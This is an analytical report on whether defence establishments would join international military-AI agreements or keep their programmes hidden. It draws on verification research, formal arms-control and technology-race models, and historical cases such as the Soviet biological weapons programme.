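# Would armed forces join international AI agreements or keep their programmes hidden?

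## What joining would mean, and what could be hidden

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that used to require human judgement, such as sifting intelligence, recommending targets or steering drones. Governments now negotiate over it at the United Nations, at a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and in direct talks between the United States and China. The results range from one-line statements to proposals for treaties. A *cooperative arrangement* here means any agreement, declaration, dialogue or treaty in which states accept shared rules or exchange information on AI. A state's *defence establishment* (its armed forces, defence ministry, military intelligence and their contractors) has the most to conceal, and nobody yet knows how it would respond to such an arrangement. It could join, win an exemption, or carry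 on in secret whatever the diplomats sign, and it could do all three at once with different programmes.

Rules that bind only civilian AI would leave out some of its most dangerous uses. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) lists targeting recommendations, command and control, and autonomous target acquisition among the military advantages AI offers. Lonergan says the US and Chinese governments are particularly worried about AI's role in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

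A military exemption would weaken civilian rules too, because AI is *dual-use*, meaning it serves both civilian and military purposes. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A rule on large data centres that exempts the military therefore exempts any computing a government chooses to call military. Models move between civilian and military use just as easily. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, call the gap between civilian and military applications unusually small. Their survey of publicly documented systems includes Defense Llama, which the US company Scale AI developed for command and targeting work, and ChatBIT, a Chinese army counterpart. Many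 of the surveyed systems rely on models and tools from civilian research.

Training a model means running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Running a model, which engineers call inference, means giving the trained model a question or an image and getting an output. AI chips are processors that do the arithmetic for both jobs very fast, and the largest models need thousands of them linked together. *Compute* is the processing capacity they supply. Because chips differ in capacity, analysts often express a stock of them in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total capacity.

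### Six degrees of taking part

Endorsing a principle is the least demanding step a defence establishment can take, because no unit has to change what it does and no documents have to be disclosed. At most, critics can quote the pledge later. For example, in November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Eight days later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

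Taking part in talks reveals a little more. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) summarises five regional consultations on military AI that the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, ran in 2025. Governments described whether and how far they were building AI into their military systems, and shared strategy documents. An attentive listener learns something from such a meeting, including from the questions an officer declines to answer. Participants also wanted to move from principles to practical tools for procurement, testing and use. That would make the talks more useful, but would also bring them closer to what armed forces prefer to keep to themselves.

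The next step is to notify others when something goes wrong. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to form a channel for AI incidents, alongside a regular dialogue. Bessent had described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency". Lonergan classes both as *confidence-building measures*, which are voluntary and lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons, and notes that neither includes any means of checking or enforcement. Notification also carries an easily underrated risk, since it means admitting a failure, and revealing where the failed system was in use, to the rival best placed to exploit both facts.

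Declaring programmes goes further, because a state must volunteer information routinely, not only after an accident. Miotto's *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* proposes building on the Vienna Document, under which members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe exchange information about their armed forces. Rivals learn from a declaration what a state thinks worth building, and if they later discover a programme that was left out, the omission looks like bad faith. A ministry that wants to avoid these risks can press for an *exclusion clause*, wording that takes military or national security uses out of an agreement or law altogether.

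The serious drawbacks of joining begin with inspection. *Verification* means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its commitments. States can do some of this without permission, using their own satellites, signals interception and other sensors, which diplomats call *national technical means*. On-site inspection needs the host's permission and can expose its secrets. Daley writes that a monitor checking whether a training run stayed under an agreed size might ask about chip inventories, network traffic and the work itself, and could in the process learn how quickly a state can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks lie and which sites support national security work. The usual remedy is *managed access*, a set of rules that let the host shield its secrets while inspectors check one agreed question.

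The Pentagon routinely plans for this problem. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) makes one of its under secretaries responsible for "countermeasures associated with arms control and non-proliferation initiatives" that could affect its most secret programmes. Such countermeasures need not involve cheating and can be as simple as covering equipment with a cloth before a visit. But the under secretary's job includes protecting secret programmes even from treaties the United States might itself want.

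Accepting limits means giving up capability. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives the standard reason for reluctance. One-sided restraint could put a state at a strategic disadvantage, so governments may refuse to limit themselves unless they can trust others to do the same.

A state need not take these steps in order. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the tonnage of battleships but made no provision for inspection. In Daley's test case, the United States and China would declare very large training runs and open them to monitoring, but neither would promise to stop. Whether armed forces would join therefore depends on the step in question. An army willing to endorse a principle may still refuse an inspector, so evidence that it would accept one is of little use in predicting whether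 it would accept the other.

### Open, closed and covert programmes

Secrecy comes in degrees as well. A programme is open if its existence and general purpose are public. THeMIS, a robotic ground vehicle from the Estonian company Milrem, is an example, since its maker, purpose and use in Ukraine are on record. The record still has gaps, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that THeMIS has autonomous navigation but only "potentially" targeting.

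A *closed programme* is one that outsiders know exists but whose contents are secret. Investigative reporters revealed that the Israeli military used AI to generate targets in Gaza. Israel has since denied that AI selects targets without human involvement, but has said little about how the systems work, according to the research paper *Through a Glass, Darkly*.

A *covert programme* is one whose existence the state hides. Outsiders can cite only past examples, because a programme they can name is no longer covert. The Federation of American Scientists cites Timber Wind, a US nuclear rocket project that was once an "unacknowledged" special access programme. Special access programmes protect information more tightly than its classification level would normally require. The American categories match the distinction between covert programmes and those known to exist fairly well. Officials may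 admit that an acknowledged programme exists, but the existence of an unacknowledged one is classified. They must report both kinds to Congress. A third kind, the "waived" programme, is exempt from the normal notification rules, and only eight senior members of the defence committees may be told about it.

Under that arrangement, officials in the United States, at least, can legally keep military AI work hidden, through established offices, reviews and paperwork. The Department of Defense justifies the secrecy on the grounds that the protected capabilities are key to gaining and keeping military advantage. It would be surprising if no AI work had this protection, but that is an inference from how the system works, not evidence of any particular programme.

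### Hardware, models, uses and accidents

"Hiding military AI" can mean four different things, and they vary a great deal in difficulty.

A state could hide chips and the buildings that house them. Baker and colleagues say a monitor must check that declared computing is what its owner claims and establish that no undeclared computing exists. The second task requires accounting for everything that known data centres do and ruling out secret data centres and large scattered collections of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on defeating the checks.

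A state could hide models instead. A finished model is a file, so a government can train one in a well-known data centre, copy it to a classified network and adapt it there. It can also skip most of the training by starting from somebody else's civilian model. Satellite pictures of the data centre would not reveal either method.

How a model is used is even harder to observe, because the same language model can summarise supply reports and rank targets. A government can admit to owning the chips and the model but say nothing about the targets, which is roughly Israel's position.

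Then there are accidents. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) relays a CNN report that in spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to combine open sources with secret intercepts about a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the resulting report described it as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were in the air and a boarding party was preparing when a closer review found the mistake. Feng writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the story, but *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), by an American shipping journalist, gives the same outline. Both articles depend on CNN and its unnamed sources.

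The public learned of this accident in September, months after it happened, and CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. An incident channel would exist to report events like this, but an officer might understandably prefer not to report one. A near miss is also easier to hide than a big data centre, because people mostly just have to keep quiet about it, whereas hiding a data centre takes builders, a power supply and years of discipline.

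### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

Arms control has dealt with dual-use technology before, so we can't conclude much from the fact that AI is dual-use. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) sorts twenty-four military technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one. Integration is how widely the technology is used across the rest of the armed forces and the economy. Distinguishability determines how much monitoring an agreement needs, while integration determines how much damage the monitoring does, because inspecting a widely used technology also exposes information unrelated to the agreement.

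Long-range missiles do well on both tests. No civilian structure looks like a missile silo, and missiles have a narrow use. Nuclear technology does badly on the first test, because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but its uses are also narrow, so states could let inspectors in without exposing the rest of their forces. Technologies that fail both tests fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where states have failed to reach agreements on almost every technology, including drones and cyber weapons. They expect AI to fall there too, because any sign of a system's military purpose would lie deep in its code, and states will resist showing code that could reveal details of other forces and products.

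Limits on AI models are also harder to verify than limits on missiles. A scrapped missile is gone, but deleting a model achieves nothing if a copy survives elsewhere. Test flights reveal a missile's range, but outside observers can't see what a model is able to do, because two identical halls of chips may hold systems of very different power.

Counting chips is a reasonable way to look for large training runs, but it would miss some military AI. Daley regards these runs as fairly visible, because they need power, cooling, networking and a great many processors from a concentrated supply chain. Compute is also only a proxy for capability. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and reasoning models can gain new abilities from extra computing when they answer, with no new training run to detect. The methods that Baker and colleagues examine are meant for thousands of chips working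 for months, so a recognition model on board an attack drone would be far too small for them to detect.

The disagreement is therefore narrower than it seems. Hardware monitoring might one day work for the largest systems, but nobody has a comparable method for small systems or for how systems of any size are used. For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do rather than what they own. That avoids most of the inspection problem, but other states can respond only after the harm is done.

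### What the evidence can show

No single kind of evidence shows whether armed forces would join. A vote or signature shows a state's declared position but not its conduct. The wording of a law or treaty shows which activities the drafters left out, but not whether the military would have complied if those activities had been covered. Formal models show what states would do if they wanted what the modeller assumes. Earlier arms control shows how states behaved under real pressure, but mostly with weapons that were easier to see than AI.

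Published strategies contain what a ministry chose to release. Leaks and investigative reporting reveal some of the rest, but unevenly, because they depend on people who are willing and able to talk, and talking is far riskier in some countries than in others. Technical studies estimate what a monitor could detect, given assumptions about how hard the other side tries to hide its work. Simulations and surveys record what people choose when their choices have no real consequences.

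Silence is the hardest to interpret, because a ministry that publishes nothing about an AI programme may be running a covert one, may be keeping quiet about something mundane, or may have no programme.

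## Formal models of when states accept being watched

A ministry's silence can mean almost anything, so some researchers study its incentives instead. They build formal models, which are simplified games where imaginary states have fixed goals and a few choices. They work out the equilibrium, a set of choices in which no state would gain by changing only its own. People rarely dispute the mathematics, but whether the results apply to military AI depends on the assumptions, which differ a good deal between models.

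### How much watching a deal needs, and how much it can bear

Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could in principle agree to the same balance of power without one. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that such agreements are rare because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help an attack. They consider the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state could end that fear by allowing inspections.

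The game has two players, a state that might arm and a rival that watches it. Each round, the rival either acts against the first state (through war, sanctions or its own arms build-up) or offers terms for settling their disputes. The first state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can still pay for new weapons in secret, though the effort may fail. The rival then receives a signal of whether the first state has cheated. This signal can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm, and it is more reliable when monitors are in the country. Without a deal, the first state keeps monitors out and arms itself, and the rival either tolerates this or responds.

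A deal survives only if cheating doesn't pay. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt to arm, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds within the round. S is the value that the deal creates and a cheat would forfeit. G is how much better off the state would be if it had just armed than if it were punished, k is the cost of arming, and δ discounts the future. The right-hand side is the expected profit from cheating. The term in square brackets on the left is the chance that cheating is discovered, either because monitors notice the attempt before it succeeds or because it succeeds and everyone in the game then learns of it.

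More monitoring always helps to meet this condition. So if monitoring did no harm, some deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. Coe and Vaynman's reasoning holds even for a decisive weapon that a state could build quickly. With perfect monitoring, the watcher would learn of a breach at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed, and until then both sides would save the cost of arming.

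Monitoring also harms the watched state, because inspectors at a base may learn how to attack it or notice that the state's other forces are weaker than they look. Past some level of openness, the watcher would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. The watched state foresees this and refuses to open that far. A deal therefore needs enough monitoring to deter the watched state from cheating, but not so much that the watcher would take advantage. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, there is no deal. Coe and Vaynman get the same main results in an online appendix where both states can arm.

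An invented example shows how this can happen. It differs from Coe and Vaynman's model because it treats exposure as a simple loss to the watched state and leaves out the watcher's temptation. Suppose a state gains 6 if it cheats undetected and loses 4 if it is caught. If m is the chance of detection, its average gain from cheating is 6(1 − m) − 4m, which falls to zero at m = 0.6. Weaker monitoring won't deter cheating. Now suppose the deal is worth 3 to the state, and exposure reduces that value by v × m. The state will accept monitoring only if v × m is no more than 3.

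| Cost of being caught | Exposure cost (v) | Lowest m that deters cheating | Highest m the state accepts | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 4 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.50 | No |
| 8 | 6 | 0.43 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 1 | 4 | 0.86 | 0.75 | No |

With v at 4, a deal works at any detection chance between 0.60 and 0.75. With v at 6, the state refuses monitoring even at detection chances well below what a deal needs. The last two rows change the punishment instead. Doubling it makes possible the deal that exposure had ruled out, because weaker monitoring is now enough. Cutting it to 1 rules out a deal that worked before.

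Punishment may well be the weak point in practice. An occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, argues that Washington is typically "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The paper is openly hostile to most arms control, and its general claim about American habits is hard to test. But if foreign governments believe it, they will expect light punishment, and inspections will have to be more intrusive to compensate.

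The illustration assumes a value for the deal, which matters as much as the other numbers. Weisiger (2024) points out in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that the question of why adversaries would negotiate at all comes before enforcement. A general staff that expects to win an AI race may value a deal at 2 instead of 3. With v at 4, it would accept monitoring only up to 0.5, and the deal in the first row would no longer be possible, even with the same technology and inspectors.

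Coe and Vaynman test their theory against the attempts to disarm Iraq between 1990 and 2003, the great powers' disarmament talks between the world wars, and Cold War negotiations. They find that states reached agreements where spies and satellites were enough to check compliance or where negotiators made inspection fairly harmless, and failed to reach them elsewhere. These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of all the world's arming over two centuries, so the cases are important, but this doesn't mean the trade-off caused 40 per cent of it. The theory is better at explaining than at predicting. In the missile talks of the 1980s, both superpowers went from seeing the trade-off as severe to seeing it as mild within a few years, partly because negotiators had found a less revealing way to inspect. A forecast based on officials' views in 1983 would therefore have been wrong.

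### What changes when the weapon is software

In this theory, the trade-off gets worse when inspectors have to look closely or when other secrets are kept at the same site. Coe and Vaynman contrast a state where civilian firms own the relevant sites and a free press reports on them with one where the military owns the sites and the government controls the press. Inspection does the first state little harm, because outsiders already know much of what inspectors would learn.

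Most large countries with AI industries have sites of both sorts. A commercial data centre that trade journalists write about is near the easy end, and a classified military cluster is near the hard end. The same government could reasonably accept monitors at the data centre and refuse them at the military cluster. But a commercial site moves towards the hard end as soon as an intelligence agency rents part of it, which is the kind of sharing Daley describes.

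Some of the model's simplifications fit AI badly. Coe and Vaynman assume that everybody immediately learns when a state succeeds in arming, because the state wants to use its new strength in bargaining. The owner of a software tool that works only while its victim is unaware of it has a strong reason to keep it secret. In that case only monitoring can reveal the cheating, and the bracketed term in the formula shrinks from λ + τ(1 − λ) to τ. With λ at 0.3 and τ at 0.5, the chance of exposure would fall from 0.65 to 0.5, so monitoring would have to be more effective to deter the same state. But a state can't win concessions with a weapon nobody knows about, so it would gain less from cheating in peacetime. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

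Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their model. They note that a modest rate would change little, but that a high rate would make deals harder to sustain, since a state that expects punishment even when it complies has less reason to comply. False alarms were presumably rare with warships but could be common with AI, because a company training a commercial model and an army training a military one may run the same kind of job on the same kind of chips.

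A treaty could avoid the need to distinguish military from civilian technology by limiting both. Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the interwar powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have removed the need to tell tractor factories from tank factories. But the ban would have deprived the civilian economy of motor vehicles, and no government would have accepted that. A ceiling on all very large AI training runs, whatever their purpose, follows the same logic. It would do less harm to the civilian economy because it would leave most civilian AI unrestricted, but it would leave most military AI unrestricted too.

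### Placing AI on two scales

Vaynman and Volpe use two properties of a technology to predict how the trade-off will play out. Distinguishability determines the least monitoring an agreement needs, and integration determines the most that states will accept.

Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by a technology's physical features, whether its military development follows a separate path, whether armed forces deploy it in a recognisable way, and how fast somebody could convert the civilian version. AI scores poorly on nearly all of these because the same chips and models serve military and civilian purposes and conversion is quick. Deployment is a partial exception, since a model on a classified network is plainly in government hands, but outsiders can't see the network. They judge integration by the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit. AI has a great many uses, and an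 extra copy of a model costs almost nothing. Their forecast that AI will land in the "dead zone" where agreements on limits fail follows reasonably from these criteria.

The evidence behind the forecast is thinner than its tone suggests, because Vaynman and Volpe never scored AI. Their data set covers weapons and the platforms that carry them, and it leaves out components and technologies that only make other weapons work better. They explain that most of these would count as both indistinguishable and integrated, and that states had little interest in limiting them anyway, so including them would make the theory look stronger than it deserves. Much military AI is, by their own description, this kind of enabling technology, so they are extending the pattern to a class of technology that they had good reasons to exclude.

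Only five technologies are in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Biotechnology does have a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for their argument because it has serious verification problems, which is fair as evidence about whether states can check on one another. But the convention also suggests that states will join a ban on a dead-zone technology, since they signed this one without the inspections that would have exposed them. A treaty on military AI with no means of checking it could attract armed forces because it would not expose their programmes.

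How easily a technology's military uses can be told apart from its civilian ones can change over time. Early satellites were few and specialised, and American analysts could tell scientific ones from military ones. From about 1970, satellites and spacecraft took on so many jobs that a craft able to dock with a satellite for repairs could also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. Long-range rockets became easier to tell from space launchers once the superpowers put their missiles in silos while the launchers stayed on open pads. Those changes resulted from choices made by armed forces, which could also make military AI easier to distinguish, for instance by running military models only at dedicated sites. However, they would lose the use of cheap commercial capacity and show their rivals where to look.

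AI is too broad to score as a single technology, so the table below applies Vaynman and Volpe's criteria to four kinds of system. The placings are this report's interpretation and not part of their data.

| System | Could an observer tell the military version apart? | How widely is it used? | Prospects for a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training cluster | The building is visible, its purpose isn't | Widely | Poor, unless the rule covers civilian clusters too |
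| General-purpose language model | No, one file can do both jobs | Very widely | Poor |
| Target-recognition software in an attack drone | The drone perhaps, its software no | Increasingly widely | Poor for the software |
| AI advising on nuclear launch | Yes, it has no civilian counterpart | Very narrowly | Good on paper |

The last row shows a weakness in the method. A system that advises on nuclear launch would score about as well as a missile in a silo, but it is hard to imagine a general showing it to a foreign inspector. Vaynman and Volpe's integration scale measures how many unrelated secrets an inspector might come across, but not how valuable the inspected system's own secrets are. Coe and Vaynman's version of the trade-off handles this case better, because the ceiling falls whenever what inspectors learn would help an attack, however widely the technology is spread. For nuclear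 command, a promise about conduct, such as keeping a human in the decision, is more realistic than a limit that requires inspection.

### When a state gains by showing what it has

Armed forces show off some of their capabilities by holding parades, inviting journalists to demonstrations and boasting to parliaments. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal* examines when it makes sense to do this with a clandestine capability, meaning one that works only as long as the rival doesn't know about the weakness it exploits. A tank still works after the enemy reads about it, but a tool that exploits a software flaw may be worthless once the enemy finds and fixes the flaw.

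In International Security's interview *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long set out two tests for whether a state should reveal a capability. The tests are whether the state has other ways of doing the same job and how easily a rival could fix the weakness the capability exploits. A state can safely reveal a capability that it can replace and the rival can't easily counter, but it should hide one that is irreplaceable and easy to counter. Other combinations call for judgement.

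The value of revealing a secret weapon also depends on timing. In a major war, a state uses what it has. In a crisis, revealing the weapon may make the rival back down, but unless the state can lock in the political gain, the rival can fix the weakness and challenge the state again in two years. Long thinks revealing is most useful in peacetime competition, where it can steer the rival's spending for years.

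The US Navy first hid its ability to track Soviet missile submarines and later disclosed it, because it changed its view of how easily the Soviets could counter the tracking. In the 1960s only the United States had this ability, and it kept quiet because it expected the Soviets to defeat the tracking fairly easily if they learned of it. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the Soviets moved their submarines closer to home and built longer-range missiles for them. By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of its ability, and its admirals were discussing it with Congress because they had become confident that Soviet shipyards would struggle to build quieter submarines.

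Green and Long don't discuss AI targeting software in these works, but their tests carry over to it fairly well. Long uses cyber tools as his example of something easily fixed. If a tool depends on one flaw and the state has nothing else like it, the state should never mention it. A state with many similar tools could sacrifice one as a warning. If AI makes such flaws easier to find, each one becomes more replaceable, which favours revealing tools. But defenders can also find and patch flaws faster, which favours using tools before they stop working. Neither effect gives a state any reason to let an inspector see its stock of tools.

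Targeting software combines two capabilities. One is the ability to search large volumes of imagery and intercepts and propose targets faster than human analysts can. Rivals can't neutralise that speed, so an army loses little by revealing it and may intimidate them. The other is the ability to recognise targets by cues such as a heat signature or a pattern of radio traffic. An enemy who learns the cues can fake or suppress them, possibly within days. An army that follows Green and Long's advice will therefore advertise the speed and hide the cues. But an outsider would need the cues, and the error rates that go with them, to judge whether the software confuses civilians with soldiers.

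Drones are easier to show. They are physical objects, armies own them in large numbers, and the enemy will recover wrecks soon after the fighting starts, so there is little reason to hide the airframe. Armies have more reason to hide how a drone behaves when someone jams its radio link, since an enemy could design a defence around that. The public may therefore see a drone on a parade ground without knowing whether it selects its own targets.

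Holmes (2020), reviewing the article in *Article Review 145*, makes a similar division in general terms. A navy can convince others that it can hit ships at a certain distance while keeping the missile's technical details secret. Holmes also notes that advocates of extreme secrecy tend to forget that crews who never practise with a weapon in realistic conditions will probably use it badly. This should be a particular worry with AI, because operators have to learn when to distrust the output.

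Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, described US policy in terms close to the theory's: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage" (quoted in Green and Long 2017, *Invisible Doomsday Machines*). A ministry that reveals a capability chooses what to show, when and to whom, whereas an inspection agreement gives the other side a say in all three. Public displays of military AI are therefore weak evidence that an army would accept verification.

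Voluntary declarations can also mislead. Green and Long recount that in the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false details about how. This was a success from the Pentagon's point of view, because the Soviets took the threat seriously and, as far as the CIA could tell in 1988, had fielded nothing to counter it. But a rival who knows that states do this will discount any voluntary declaration about AI, including honest ones, so a declaration is useful only in proportion to how much of it others can check.

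Secrecy inside governments adds another difficulty. Special access programmes inform so few people that, according to Green and Long, even players in classified war games may have to take a capability on trust. One American war-gamer called such capabilities "magic pixie dust". The same rules could keep a diplomat from knowing what an inspection clause would expose, so the person negotiating m in the earlier illustration may not know v. A ministry in that position is safest objecting to everything, and a negotiator has no good way to tell its serious objections from its automatic ones.

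### Whether it is safer to know how far a rival has got

The drawback of openness discussed so far is military exposure. Researchers who model technology races have found that learning about a rival's progress may also make both sides reckless.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everybody with probability 1 − s. A success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to all, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

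Armstrong and colleagues solve the game for teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for a race between two teams:

| Maximum capability (μ) and enmity (e) | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
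| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest throughout, though it would be odd to hope that a state doesn't know its own capability. For monitoring, the relevant comparison is between the last two columns, and whether secrecy or openness is safer depends on the row. When teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own, the leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the runner-up, and sets its safety at its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, that means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance of disaster. When teams know only their own capability, strong teams feel secure and behave carefully, and a reckless winner emerges only if every team happens to be weak. Secrecy is therefore safer in the first row, but openness is safer in the third, where enmity is lower. People who cite this model to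 argue that transparency is dangerous tend to omit the low-enmity result, although Armstrong and colleagues report it.

The bigger objection is to the rule that the top score always wins, because research is partly luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the set-up for two states but makes the better performer only more likely to win. A number m, called decisiveness (unrelated to the detection chance in the earlier illustration), sets how much a lead improves the chance of winning. If one state is ahead by 0.1 after subtracting its spending on safety, its chance of winning is about 52 per cent at m = 1, 65 per cent at m = 6 and 99 per cent at m = 50.

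This means the warning about openness holds only in some cases. When rivals know how far apart they are, they cut corners if the gap is small and take more care if it is large. At high decisiveness and high enmity, the added corner-cutting outweighs the added care, so secrecy is safer. At lower decisiveness, a small lead isn't worth a disaster, so the added care outweighs the corner-cutting and openness is safer. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the safer option switches at m = 6. At very low decisiveness, nobody takes risks, so information makes no difference.

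They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, because a loser may run dangerous tests too. That raises the risk whatever the states know about each other. Each state bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness, so it takes less care. This surely applies to military AI, since an army can have an accident without being in the lead. Somewhat reassuringly, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which presents a related model, finds that a laggard holds off using a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the rivalry is moderate or the laggard isn't very capable.

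Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical cases. The most telling is the missile race of the late 1950s. Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages" but offered no proof, perhaps hoping that the Americans would give up. The Americans sped up instead, and by 1961, when they discovered the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had 4. In the space race after Sputnik, by contrast, both sides could see that the contest was close, which made them hurry. These examples make the mechanisms believable, but four cases that fit four categories do not test the model. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn readers against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

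How decisive a military AI race would be depends on what the armies are racing for. Competition over targeting software has no end point. One side's version may be somewhat better this year, but that advantage, though real, is rarely decisive, and openness calms rivals in that situation. A race for a system that would give its owner sudden and lasting superiority is much closer to the one Armstrong and colleagues model, and publishing a ranking of each side's progress could do harm there.

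Decisiveness can also rise over time. Emery-Xu and colleagues link it to how sure scientists are about how to develop the technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long the work would take, and they had stopped publishing. If AI follows the same course, armed forces will find it easiest to be open early, when rivals have least to fear from one another's progress, and hardest once developers know how to proceed. To the extent that adding chips now yields predictably better models, part of that early period has already passed.

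What a monitor reports also matters. In the race models, the danger comes from learning how close the rival is. A public inventory of a state's chips and best models would reveal that. A statement that no training run exceeded an agreed size would reveal much less and be less useful to an attacker. A cautious defence ministry would therefore have reason to prefer the statement, although its rivals would have to trust whoever issued it.

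Neither race model covers covert programmes, because in both of them every player knows that the others are racing. The results therefore apply to closed programmes, where rivals know that work is going on but not how far it has got. Emery-Xu and colleagues' closest example of a covert programme is South Africa's, which produced its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990. Outsiders suspected that the programme existed but didn't know how far it had got, and this secrecy kept South Africa's neighbours from starting a race. Khrushchev's unproven boasts, by contrast, brought the Soviet Union a much larger competitor.

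## What armed forces did under earlier arms control and environmental treaties

South Africa did not break any treaty by building nuclear bombs, because it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1991. Where governments had signed treaties, some armed forces cheated for years, while others obtained exemptions or let foreign officers count their missiles. Six cases allow a rough comparison.

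| Case | What the state promised | What the military kept back | How outsiders learned of it | How long that took | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | To have none | A programme with 40 to 50 sites | A defector | About 18 years | Moscow admitted the programme, but its military laboratories stayed closed |
| Iraq's nuclear programme | To keep nuclear work peaceful and declare all material | Secret uranium enrichment | A lost war, a defector and forced inspections | About 10 years | The Additional Protocol gave inspectors wider rights |
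| Fuel for naval reactors | To put nuclear material under safeguards | A right to withdraw submarine fuel | The standard agreement is public | No time | Nothing yet, since no state has used the right |
| Military emissions | To limit or report national emissions | Fuel for some operations abroad, and much of the detail | The exemption was public, and researchers estimated the amounts | More than 20 years for a rough global figure | The Paris Agreement dropped the exemption, but reporting is still patchy |
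| INF and START missiles | To destroy or cap them | Design secrets and, later, a banned Russian missile | US intelligence | About five years, by US accounts | The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, and New START expired in 2026 |
| Syria's chemical weapons | To destroy all stocks | The means to carry out further attacks | The attacks themselves | Three years from attack to formal finding | Investigators gained a mandate to name the attacker |

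### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons. Britain's original draft also banned research and provided for on-site inspections. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, recounts that American and Soviet negotiators deleted both provisions before the signing in April 1972. The Soviet Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, and the Soviet Union signed the convention knowing that nobody would have the right to inspect its sites.

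The Soviet defence ministry ran some of the biological weapons programme's 40 to 50 sites. Others belonged to the agriculture and health ministries or to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. At least seven or eight plants were ready to produce thousands of tons of biological agents between them within a year of receiving an order.

Biopreparat used civilian research to hide its work on biological weapons. According to CISSM (2019), a presentation from the University of Maryland centre where Leitenberg was a researcher, Biopreparat gave its institutes an "open legend" of civilian research, and about 15 per cent of the work was civilian. Staff who saw more than the civilian work were told a "closed legend", that the research was for defence against biological attack. Only 30 of the 4,200 employees at Vector, a virus institute, had clearance to know that the work was offensive. Many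 of the others probably guessed. Igor Domaradski, one of the programme's senior scientists, said that only an infant could have failed to understand what the work was for.

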